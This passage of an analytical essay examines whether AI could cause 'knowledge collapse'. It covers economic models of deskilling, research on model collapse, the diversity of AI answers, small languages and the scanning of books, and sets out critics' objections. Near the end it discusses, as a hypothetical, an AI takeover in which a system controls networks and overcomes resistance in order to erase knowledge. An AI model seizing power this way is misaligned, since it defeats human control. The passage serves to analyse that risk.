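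The economists accept part of this. Their paper says that minimum years of medical training guarantee a baseline of effort, and the MIT Stone Center adds that AI would erode but not eliminate collective knowledge where learning is "sticky" in this way. That makes collapse less likely in medicine, where it would do the most harm. But the protection lasts only as long as the training requirements do, and if hospitals came to trust AI, they would have a reason to press for shorter training.

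Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the elasticity by studying teams, firms or jurisdictions that adopt AI assistants at different times. Researchers would compare how much documentation, explanation and other public material people produce before and after adoption. Kallel and El Louadi think it especially important to count people who stop contributing altogether, because they expect these departures to drive a collapse more than small cuts in everyone's effort.

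They also point out that a fall in public posts isn't the same as a fall in learning, since people may still be reasoning about the same problems in private chats, where researchers can't see them. People's response to AI in the first year may also differ from their response after their profession has changed its habits. Contributions to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia did decline in some areas after ChatGPT appeared, but that doesn't establish an elasticity above 4.

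### Can AI replenish general knowledge?

The basic model assumes that AI gives advice about individual cases and contributes nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption most open to challenge from evidence, since AI systems have already made discoveries that any scientist can use. In their simplified version of the model, they add a term, γ·A(a), to the law of motion, where A(a) is the output of an AI with accuracy a, and γ is the rate at which that output adds to general knowledge. If γ is large enough, better AI can increase the stock of general knowledge even while people study less.

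*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* has an extension that deals with part of this objection. It allows AI to produce "synthetic data", new information that doesn't depend on human effort, as when a program learns a game by playing against itself or finds a proof that software can check. The extension adds a fixed amount, τ_syn, in every period:

X′ = [Σ² + 1/(X + λ_G·I·e + τ_syn)]⁻¹

The stock of knowledge then can't end up at zero, because the AI keeps adding to it. More accurate advice still lowers the stock, because people still study less.

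Even a modest contribution from AI changes the worked example a great deal. If AI adds a tenth of what people used to add in the fragile community, the stock settles at about 0.95 instead of falling toward zero. The chance of a correct general estimate is then about 67 percent, down from 90 percent, which is a serious decline but not a collapse. If AI added as much as people once did, it could hold the stock at its old level with nobody studying.

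The remaining disagreement is about what happens as AI improves. The economists hold AI's contribution, τ_syn, fixed while they raise the accuracy of its advice. Kallel and El Louadi let the contribution grow with accuracy, which seems more realistic if the same technical progress improves both. Their case is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. The economists' case is stronger in fields where checking is slow or expensive, because an AI that learns from its own unchecked output may only repeat its mistakes.

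AI can also make human effort more useful to others, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. In the equations, this has the same effect as better pooling, because λ_G and I appear only as a product. The economists examine better pooling in another extension, where the effective size of the pool is I₀ + exp(η·τ_A), with I₀ its size before AI and η the rate at which better AI enlarges it. The stock still falls toward zero as advice becomes extremely accurate if η is below 1/[2(α−1)].

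That limit again depends on the unmeasured elasticity, α. If α is 1.2, the limit is 2.5, and avoiding the result would require each extra unit of AI precision to multiply the AI-driven part of the pool by at least 12. If α is 2, the limit is 0.5 and the multiple is about 1.6.

Kallel and El Louadi also raise the possibility that AI advice will deteriorate as the human knowledge behind it shrinks. In the original equations, τ_A stays the same even after general knowledge has disappeared. Worse advice would hurt people who relied on it, but it would also give them a reason to study again. This could slow the decline, unless so little knowledge already remained that studying was no longer worthwhile.

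### The missing older teachers

The people in the model live for one period, and everyone in a cohort is identical. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a reply published on Substack, Robbins objects that this leaves out older people whose main work is passing on what they know. Robbins draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues into why women live so long after their childbearing years. In every human population studied, including hunter-gatherers, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. Hawkes and her colleagues propose that people evolved to live long partly because grandmothers helped children survive.

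Experienced doctors and engineers play a similar part, according to Robbins. They teach because they care about their students and their reputations. AI advice about their own cases doesn't weaken those motives, so they would keep adding to general knowledge even after younger people had stopped. Robbins points out that their contribution is mathematically the same as the economists' synthetic data, and that it too rules out general knowledge ending up at zero in the long run.

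The objection is correct about the equations, but it assumes a continuing supply of experienced people. Today's senior doctors became good teachers by working through difficult cases when they were young. If today's junior doctors leave those cases to AI, fewer people will be able to teach in thirty years, and the contribution from older teachers would then shrink too. The economists' paper cites Enrique Ide's work on a closely related problem, in which firms that automate entry-level tasks interrupt the passing of tacit knowledge from experts to novices.

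Robbins recommends that senior practitioners audit AI output over time and use the errors they find to improve standards, documentation and training data. This would make good use of existing experts, but to last, it would also have to give younger people enough practice to succeed them.

### Is good advice useless to people who don't understand it?

Collapse is so harmful in the model because the economists assume that getting one's own case right is worth nothing without general knowledge (Δ_I = 0). In the paper's example, a doctor who observes the symptoms but doesn't correctly understand the disease can't treat it.

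That argument is convincing for a doctor who has to choose the treatment, but less so for a patient whose AI names the right drug and dose. Aspirin, for example, helped people before anyone knew how it worked. With agentic AI, the user may not even have to follow instructions, since the AI can carry out the task itself.

If advice has some value of its own, the benefit of a little more effort becomes λ_I·g(σ⁻² + λ_I·e + τ_A)·(Δ_I + Δ_X·G(X)), as follows from the paper's payoff function. This is positive even when X is zero, so people always study a little and the stock never quite reaches zero. The difference to the stock may be tiny. With Δ_I = 0.1 and Δ_X = 0.9, the fragile community's stock would settle at about 0.004. But welfare would no longer fall to zero, because people who understood nothing would still benefit from good advice. None of the paper's three main extensions relaxes this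 assumption. (The third lets people separate learning about their own case from learning of general use, and finds that collapse remains possible unless the separation is complete.)

The assumption also determines when the harm would occur. If people can't use advice they don't understand, a community suffers as its general knowledge declines, even while the AI works perfectly. If they can use it, most of the harm doesn't occur until the AI fails or its owner withdraws it. In that case, the economists' argument becomes one part of the dependence argument, because it explains why people stop learning but not why the AI would stop working.

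### Making AI advice less accurate on purpose

Because highly accurate advice can lower welfare, the economists consider a regulator that adds random noise with precision κ to each recommendation. The noise reduces the advice's effective precision from τ_A to 1/(1/τ_A + 1/κ). For example, if the AI and the noise both have a precision of 4, users receive advice with a precision of 2.

For communities with α below 1.25, the best policy in the model has two phases. The regulator first suppresses AI advice completely, so people have to study and the stock of general knowledge recovers. Once the stock is safely above the tipping point, the regulator allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that maximizes long-run welfare. A community that already has enough general knowledge can skip the first phase, and one whose AI is less accurate than the cap doesn't need the cap.

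The first phase works only if it begins before the stock falls to the tipping point, which is about 0.037 in the fragile community without AI. The stock would take roughly 270 periods to fall that low, leaving plenty of time to act, but waiting would make recovery very slow. If the regulator banned AI advice after 100 periods, when the stock was about 0.10, it would at first grow by only about half a percent per period.

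The economists' measure of success leaves out this harm because it averages welfare over an infinite future, in which any temporary phase counts for nothing, however long or painful. But the harm would matter to people living through the ban, such as a patient who got a worse diagnosis for the sake of knowledge that might benefit someone born a century later. A regulator would also need to know the best level of accuracy, which depends on the same unmeasured elasticity.

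Kallel and El Louadi add political objections. No developer wants to make its product worse, and a company or country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. An international agreement would be hard to verify, and hard to write because accuracy has many dimensions. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic, since several already restrict how members give advice, and they suggest usage warnings like those on medicines as a milder measure. They would prefer to strengthen the institutions that check and share human knowledge, such as universities, professional bodies and open repositories. A country can do this without waiting for others, and the policy is consistent with the economists' result that better pooling always raises welfare.

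### One AI for everything, or many specialized ones

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that a single AI that learns from everyone can distort what a community believes, even though it may pool information better. They start from the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread. Each person begins with a noisy estimate of some quantity, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people she listens to. Eventually everyone agrees. Since all the starting estimates are equally reliable, the best consensus would be their simple average. The "learning gap" is the distance between that average and the actual consensus.

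The gap depends on who listens to whom. Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and two people from the same group are ten times as likely to be connected as two people from different groups. In each round, the smaller group takes about 17 percent of its opinion from the larger one, while the larger takes about 5 percent from the smaller. The larger group has 67 percent of the people, but its starting estimates end up with about 78 percent of the influence.

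The researchers then add an AI that averages everyone's current estimates, giving some groups more weight than others, and reports the result to everyone. Its output in each round is ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·m, where a is its previous output, m is the new average, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for an AI that updates more slowly. People mix the AI's output into their own estimates, so the AI learns partly from its own earlier output. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with model collapse.

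When both groups rely on the AI equally, training data that lean too far toward the larger group widen the gap. With a two-to-one majority, this happens whenever the larger group has more than 80 percent of the training weight. Favoring the smaller group doesn't reliably solve the problem. When people rely on the AI only a little, favoring the smaller group helps if the groups are moderately segregated, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and widens the gap if they hardly communicate.

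The main theorem is about an AI whose developers don't know how segregated society is or how much each group relies on AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, some range of training weights improves learning in every case, but if it updates too quickly, there is essentially no such range. Improving learning in every case is a demanding standard, since the cases include every level of reliance from almost none to almost total, so a fast AI could still improve learning in a particular society.

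Specialized AI systems do better in the model than a single global one. Each of two topics is known at first hand by only one group, and each has its own system trained on that group. People learn more about both topics with these systems than with no AI. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global system uses the same training weights for both, and giving more weight to the group that knows one topic leaves less for the group that knows the other.

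Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. They assume that each local system learns from the right people, who may be hard to identify in practice, and that those people rely on it more than outsiders do. The global system, by contrast, has to keep each group's weight the same across topics. If the developers of one large model could give more weight to nurses on patient care and to farmers on soil, the model would behave more like a collection of local systems, and the theorem would not apply.

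The model therefore gives only limited support to the fear of an AI that integrates everything. People in it can end up agreeing on a skewed answer, but they don't lose skills or decide to stop studying, because each receives one piece of information at the start and learns nothing new afterward. The model is most useful for judging the other paper's advice to pool more knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, pooling always helps because each person's contribution is weighted by the information it contains. A single AI that overweights some groups and learns from its own output would not pool knowledge this way, so making it larger would not necessarily bring the same benefit.

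## The argument that AI text crowds out the written record and smaller languages

According to the crowding-out argument, there will be so much AI-written text that people who still want to learn will struggle to find human writing, especially in languages with few writers.

AI text is spreading on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl web archive and estimates that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The estimate relies on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes. The researchers corrected for false positives using pages from before 2022, since hardly any of them can contain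 AI text.

The AI share of web pages can rise without any loss of human writing. If 76 human pages stay online and machines add 24 more, the AI share is 24 percent. The count also includes pages that a person wrote and an AI revised. AI text is least common on the most prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central tier of the web, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent in the least central tier, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. On American government and university domains the figure was about 6 percent. Readers who know where to look can still find human writing if archives keep the older pages, but whether people will look is the harder problem.

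### Peterson's model of cheap, narrow knowledge

Peterson (2024) simulated that choice in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in January 2025. Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a narrowing of what people know, not the total loss modeled in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

The simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the two tails. In each round, 25 people choose among three options. They can draw a sample from the whole curve, which takes more effort, like spending a week in an archive. They can draw an AI sample, which takes less effort but comes only from the middle, or they can do nothing. The 100 most recent samples together form the public's picture of the truth.

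Peterson measures the error in that picture as the Hellinger distance between the true curve *p* and the public one *q*:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √∫(√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A person earns more the closer her sample moves the public curve to the true one. So when everyone else ignores the tails, a rare finding becomes more valuable, which gives people a reason to look for one. But they can't know a sample's value in advance, so they estimate it from what earlier samples earned.

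In the default version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean. After nine generations, the public curve is 0.09 from the truth if AI samples cost the same as full ones. If AI is 20 percent cheaper, the distance is 0.22, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth. A 50 percent discount raises it to 0.40. (The paper calls this 3.2 times further, but its own distances give about 4.4.)

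People correct the narrowing themselves if they notice quickly enough that rare knowledge has become valuable. Faster learning can make up for a larger discount, and a small discount does little harm even when people learn slowly. Turnover between generations does much more harm, because each new generation assumes that what the public already knows is all there is, and the AI then trims that smaller range again. Without turnover, the tails get thinner but the damage levels off. On a bell curve, samples from within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean have only about 42 percent of the original spread, and a generation that saw only those samples would start from that narrower range. Peterson's "generations" can also be layers of AI, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on an AI-edited encyclopedia entry.

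On an ordinary bell curve, the default cutoff removes about 45 percent of everything there is to know. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, which removes about 5 percent, the effect was minimal. The result therefore depends on how much real AI systems leave out, which the simulation doesn't measure. Peterson describes the curve as a metaphor, and it favors rare ideas because every sample from its tails is true. Outside the model, rare claims include neglected discoveries and many mistakes, so an AI that drops both narrows what people read without necessarily moving them further from the truth.

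Peterson also asked four chatbots of the time what philosophers say human well-being depends on, using five versions of the question. The answers mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and Avicenna, one of the most influential philosophers of the Islamic world, 83 times. When the question asked for thinkers from a named region, the answers became much more varied. A measure of evenness, which equals 1 when every name is equally common, rose from 0.55 to 0.86. Much of the rare material was evidently still in the models, and users could retrieve it with a more specific question, although they would need to know that Islamic philosophy exists before they could ask about it.

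### How a rare item vanishes from a model

Peterson's simulation concerns a narrowing of what people know, and model collapse is a similar process inside AI systems. The best-known account of it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), in which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues asked what would happen if each new model learned from text that the previous one had written. A model first loses rare content, which is called early model collapse. In late model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

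Rare content can be lost even when a model works correctly. Suppose 100 sentences describe treatments for fever, of which 99 name a common drug and one names an unusual herb. A model learns these proportions perfectly and then writes 100 new sentences, each with a 1 percent chance of naming the herb. The chance that none of them names it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a second model trained only on the new sentences cannot learn about the herb, and neither can any later model in the chain.

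If the herb survives the first round, it could still disappear in the next. After ten generations, the chance that it has vanished is more than 80 percent. Eventually only one treatment will remain, and there is a 1 percent chance that it will be the herb. Larger datasets slow this process, but they also contain rarer items, and any item that appears about once is at risk regardless of the dataset's size.

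Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They repeatedly trained it further on text that its previous version had generated from Wikipedia articles, and the output got worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first version continued with text about architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. In a second set of runs, the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every round, and performance declined only slightly.

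### What happens when the old data stay

In the fever example, somebody throws away the original 100 sentences, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of models. In one, each model's output replaced the earlier data, and in the other, it was added to that data. The experiments used language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "original" data came from AI. Errors rose from one generation to the next when the old data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it was kept.

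The researchers also proved a result for a much simpler model that fits a straight line to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, it adds as much error as the first, so the total error is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. If the data accumulate, the generations add 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the total never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the dataset grows but contains only the latest model's output.

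| Generations | Old data replaced | Larger dataset, all from the latest model | Old data kept (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The error in the intermediate case grows slowly but without limit, so more data is not enough by itself. The original data also has to stay in the training set.

In the fever example, keeping the originals means the herb can't disappear, but it can still become harder to notice. In the worst case, no new sentence names it, and after ten generations it appears in one sentence out of 1,100. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on photographs of faces. When they kept the original photographs, the models still generated varied faces but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

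Work since then has mostly narrowed the disagreement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Some require errors to grow without limit, while others count any increase in error at all. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. One team called this collapse and the other called it collapse avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic kinds, because the experiments that produce them usually delete all the earlier data. They consider the loss of rare content a real threat. (Some of them also worked on the earlier study with Gerstgrasser, so this is not an independent verdict.)

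The main challenge to the reassuring view comes from *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a mathematical paper with some experiments. It finds that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data adds a term to a model's error, and that this added error generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can be enough to stop further improvement. This and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that errors can stay below a fixed limit can both hold, because errors below that limit can still be higher than they would have been with clean data.

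Two papers fit that reading. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data, and lists accumulating real data as one way to reduce it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as significantly higher error than a model would reach with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a collapsed model could still be better than any model from five years earlier.

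For the collapse scenario, the differences between these definitions matter more than which one is right. A model that improves more slowly than it could have is a commercial problem for its developer. Even a model that became useless would not damage the texts it learned from, and anyone who used it would notice the failure. A model's loss of rare content is harder to notice because its answers still read well.

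### Are AI answers narrower than a web search?

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues measured the narrowing directly. They asked 27 language models about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, as well as people and events from 12 countries. They phrased the request for each topic in 200 different ways, such as asking for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses.

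The researchers used a language model to break each response into separate claims, about 70 million in all. A second program then grouped claims that meant the same thing, by checking whether each one logically implied the other. Finally, they calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for counting species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. Four claims that each make up 25 percent of the answers give a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 70 percent and the other three make up 10 percent each, the diversity is only about 2.6, even though all four still appear.

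For comparison, the researchers put up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic through the same process. The search results had an average diversity of 3,110. The most diverse model, GPT-5, reached 2,621, so the search results were at least 18.7 percent more diverse than any model's output. The true gap is probably larger, because the method is designed to understate the diversity of the search results.

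Retrieval, in which a system finds relevant web pages and gives passages from them to the model, raised the average diversity of answers from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more and so return to the same well-known facts. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of retrieval could disappear if AI text came to dominate the retrieved pages. AI text is already on about a quarter of the web, so it is reasonable to monitor this.

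The study did not observe a collapse. As AI text spread across the web, diversity rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest gains came with two of the newest models, Gemma 3 and GPT-5. The trend covers only models released from late 2022 to 2025 and could reverse, but so far it runs against Peterson's prediction.

The comparison with search also has limits. The study describes what a whole population of users might come across, rather than what one user learns, since nobody asks a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways and few people read 40 search results. It counts different claims without checking whether they are true, so a web page full of errors would add to the diversity of search. It also measures only what models write, so showing that people now know a narrower range of things would require studying people.

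Some of the narrowing comes from decisions that developers could change. *Narrowing the Horizon*, which examines the solutions that models propose for climate change, cites a series of studies that identify post-training as the main cause of the narrowing. In post-training, developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant and teach it to prefer some kinds of answer over others. The paper also finds that a model built for a particular subject can preserve a broader range of views. If post-training is the main cause, the missing ideas are still in the training data, and a different kind of post-training could bring out more of them.

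### Are people starting to write and talk like AI?

Language models favor certain words, and researchers can track those words in what people publish. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. Words such as "delves" suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. From the size of the jump, the researchers estimated that AI had helped write at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024.

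That finding is about people who use AI to write. Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin looked for the same change in speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* covers transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and, in a later version, podcast conversations. Speakers also used "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. Some may have been reading from scripts that AI had helped to write, although that is less likely in podcast conversations.

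In a Cornell University experiment, AI suggestions caused a more troubling kind of convergence by making Indian participants' writing more like Americans'. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write short texts about subjects such as their favorite food or festival, some with AI suggestions and some without. The writing converged partly because the suggestions tended to offer Western examples, such as Christmas for a festival. A reader would have learned less about Diwali from the texts written with suggestions, even though the participants still knew about it.

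The risk here is that languages spoken by hundreds of millions of people could become less varied, which is far from losing a language. English speakers have always picked up fashionable words, and someone who says "delve" more often can still say everything she could say before.

### Small languages on a machine-written web

For a language with few writers, a small amount of bad text can make up most of what is online. Jacob Judah described one such case in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025. Kenneth Wehr, who had taken over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles, many of them with machine translation. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr eventually asked Wikipedia to close the edition, and it agreed. Volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages told Judah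 that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

Developers often train translation systems on Wikipedia, since it can be the largest collection of text in a small language. Errors in the articles carry over into the next translation system, which people then use to produce more articles. This is the same loop that causes model collapse. The usual safeguard is to keep good human-written text in the training data alongside the generated text, but a small language may never have had much of it. People learning the language may also mistake nonsense in the articles for real usage.

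The wider figures don't show how common this is. Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on pages without any English (17.0 percent) than on pages only in English (32.8 percent). But their non-English group combines all other languages, so the results for German and Spanish can hide a different result for Greenlandic. One of their two detection programs also worked so poorly outside English that they used it only on pages containing English.

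Other knowledge, like the herbal remedies in Dennison's essay, never reaches the training data. Dennison points out that some very large languages make up little of Common Crawl, with Hindi at about 0.2 percent and Tamil, which has more than 80 million speakers, at about 0.04 percent. Dennison worries that models repeat whatever is already dominant, people take those answers as complete, and local knowledge gets even less attention.

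Wright and colleagues found evidence of this imbalance when they compared the models' claims about people and events from eight countries with the English Wikipedia and with the Wikipedia in each country's own language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more for five of the countries, and the local version significantly more for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the result applies mainly to people who do the same. A student in one of those countries who asks in English is still likely to get an outsider's account of her own history.

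Knowledge that a model leaves out can survive without it. In Dennison's example, the people who knew the remedies learned them from other people. Such knowledge disappears when nobody passes it on, and AI contributes to that only if young people ask a chatbot instead of their elders, or conclude that what the chatbot doesn't mention isn't worth asking about.

When a language dies, a lot of knowledge can be lost with it. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte (2021) examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants recorded among Indigenous peoples in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. More than three quarters of those uses were known in only one language. Not all the remedies work, but if they are forgotten, researchers can't test which ones do.

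Languages were dying long before chatbots existed. A language is in danger when parents stop speaking it to their children, usually because another language offers better schooling or work. Bromham and colleagues (2022) studied more than 6,500 languages and found that they tended to be more endangered where there were more roads and where people spent more years in school. They warned that the rate of loss could triple within 40 years. AI that works best in English gives families one more reason to switch, but the other pressures are much older and probably stronger. Greenlandic is still the official language of Greenland, and children grow up speaking it, despite what happened to its Wikipedia.

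### AI as a tool for small languages

The same technology can help a community record and teach its language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers to read phrases aloud and collected more than 300 hours of labeled recordings in ten days. It used them to build a speech recognition system that, by its own figures, transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy. Transcribing by hand is slow, and many archives hold recordings of elderly speakers that nobody has had time to transcribe.

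Larger companies have extended this to many more languages. In November 2025, Meta released open-weight speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages. According to the company, about 500 of these had no speech recognition before. The models are less reliable for languages with few recordings.

Language models can also use a written grammar. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, could translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But the model needed the grammar and the sentences, which existed only because a linguist had worked with the speakers.

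These tools preserve recorded knowledge much better than living languages. An archive of perfectly transcribed Kalamang would be valuable to scholars and to descendants who wanted to learn it, but a language survives only if people speak it to each other. The Greenlandic and Māori projects both used AI on a small language, with very different results. The most important difference was whether fluent speakers were in charge and checked the AI's output.

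### Millions of books, cut up and thrown away

Anthropic's scanning and disposal of millions of printed books appears to come closer to literal erasure than anything a chatbot writes. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, described the process in a June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit that three authors had brought against the company. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on the books, many of them secondhand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept a digital file of each book, with page images and searchable text.

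The company destroyed physical copies on a very large scale, but the ruling doesn't identify any work that was lost as a result. A printed book normally exists in hundreds or thousands of copies, so destroying one leaves the others in libraries, shops and homes. Even if the company had destroyed the last copy of a book, the scan would have preserved its text.

That scan would be a poor substitute for a library book, because Anthropic kept its files for its own use and the public can't read them. Scanning also loses anything a copy had beyond its printed text, such as an owner's notes in the margin. A company that buys secondhand books by the million could in principle destroy a scarce local history without noticing. Checking library catalogs first, and setting aside titles that few libraries hold, would prevent this at little cost. Books can also be scanned without being destroyed. Google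 scanned millions of library books and returned them to the shelves.

Copyright law gave Anthropic some reason to discard the paper copies. Alsup held that scanning purchased books was fair use, meaning it didn't require the authors' permission, partly because each digital file replaced a printed copy that no longer existed. If Anthropic had kept the printed books, it would have had two copies of each after paying for one, and its defense would have been weaker. Anthropic also held more than 7 million pirated digital copies, and Alsup refused to excuse the company for building a permanent library from them.

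## The case that the scenario is implausible

Critics of the collapse scenario can accept that people lose some skills to AI and that machine-made text crowds out some human writing, but they deny that such losses could bring down a civilization. Their objections concern how much would have to go wrong, what AI adds to human knowledge, and why people learn.

### Several things have to go wrong together

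For the scenario to come true, people would have to forget how to do some vital work, the records of that work would have to become unusable, and the AI that had taken it over would have to fail. If any one of these didn't happen, people could do the work themselves, relearn it from the records, or leave it to the AI. A critic could therefore estimate the scenario's probability by multiplying the chances of all three. The calculation below is a reconstruction of that argument with invented numbers, not a particular writer's estimate.

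Suppose that over the next century there is a 30 percent chance that people forget the work, a 20 percent chance that the records become unusable and a 10 percent chance that the AI fails for a long time. If the three events are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6 percent. A 50 percent chance that people would relearn the work in time would halve that to 0.3 percent.

The obvious reply is that these events are related. Heavy reliance on AI causes a society to lose more knowledge and leaves it with more manuals that nobody can follow. If the society also lets AI run the power supply that the AI needs, a fault is harder to contain. The next table shows two possible futures, one with deep reliance on AI and one with moderate reliance. All the numbers are again invented.

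| | Chance of this case | People forget | Records unusable | AI fails | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep reliance | 20% | 90% | 70% | 20% | 12.6% |
| Moderate reliance | 80% | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| Overall | 100% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.6% |

Each event is as likely overall as before, but the chance of all three has more than quadrupled, from 0.6 to 2.6 percent. It could go as high as 10 percent if the other two events always accompanied an AI failure, which is the least likely of the three and has a 10 percent chance.

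A critic can also make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. Three steps at 80 percent each give 51 percent, while ten give 11 percent, even if both versions describe the same scenario. Each smaller step should usually be more likely given the ones before it, but people who do this calculation often forget to raise the numbers.

The conjunction argument shows that collapse is less likely than deskilling or a long AI outage, so evidence for either of those is weak evidence for collapse. But the risk may still be too large to ignore, since most governments would take a 2.6 percent chance of losing their civilization within a century very seriously.

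### Erasing knowledge on purpose would take a takeover

*The Twilight of Wisdom* presents the fast version of the scenario as a thought experiment in which a machine deletes archives and locks libraries. To succeed, the machine would have to reach printed books in national libraries, offline backup tapes, students' laptops and the shelves in engineers' offices, in nearly two hundred countries.

A critic could argue (this too is a reconstruction) that a system capable of erasing human knowledge wouldn't need to do so to cause collapse. It would control the world's computer networks, have robots or obedient people to search buildings, and be able to overcome anyone who tried to stop it, so it could cut off water and electricity directly. The scenario would then be an AI takeover, in which an AI seizes power over humanity, and the loss of knowledge would add little to the harm.

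Erasing human knowledge could make an AI takeover harder to undo, because people who later got rid of the AI would have to rebuild without instructions. But the erasure would only worsen a disaster that had already happened, and the takeover would still need a separate explanation.

An AI's owner can change what people read without destroying anything. If most people get their history from one chatbot, a government that controls it could remove a massacre from its answers and leave every library untouched. This would take far less power than finding and destroying books worldwide, but it would also do much less damage. Anyone who goes to the library could find the original account, and engineers would quickly notice if the chatbot gave them false instructions for running a turbine. The likely result is a misinformed public, which is bad but much less serious than collapse.

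How likely a takeover is remains a separate dispute. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects the usual argument that an AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then pursue goals that are lethal to people. El Louadi's main objection is that nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement by November 2025, and that human researchers had originated every major advance in AI design since 2023. Part of this case is now weaker. The paper also described current models as narrow, which is hard to say of the systems of 2026, and Anthropic's report that Claude now writes most of the company's merged code suggests that AI is doing more of the work of improving AI. Still, writing code for human engineers is a long way from self-improvement without human help, and even further from taking over the world.

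Deliberate erasure of human knowledge is no more likely than an AI takeover. Anyone who thinks a takeover is likely already has a reason to fear AI, and losing the libraries would add little to it. The case for collapse therefore has to rest on the slow version of the scenario.

### Many AI systems instead of one

Forster's characters all depended on a single Machine. Today several companies in the United States and China sell competing AI systems, and no system holds everything that people know. A critic could reasonably say that this makes a total failure improbable, because a hospital whose AI supplier goes bankrupt can switch to another. Competition also limits what an owner can demand by threatening to withdraw its system. (This is again a reconstruction of the argument.)

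The strength of this argument depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 percent chance of a long outage over some period. If the outages are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a single shock that stops every system, such as a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips, the chance of losing all five rises to about 2 percent, some two thousand times higher. Adding a sixth or seventh system would barely lower it.

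The companies will probably suffer shared shocks because they depend on a small number of chip makers and data-center operators. El Louadi says four firms control 90 percent of computing power, a figure credited to the technology critic Meredith Whittaker, who uses it to argue that concentrated power is a more urgent problem than superintelligence. Even if the true share is much lower, a hospital's main AI supplier and its backup may both rent machines in the same building.

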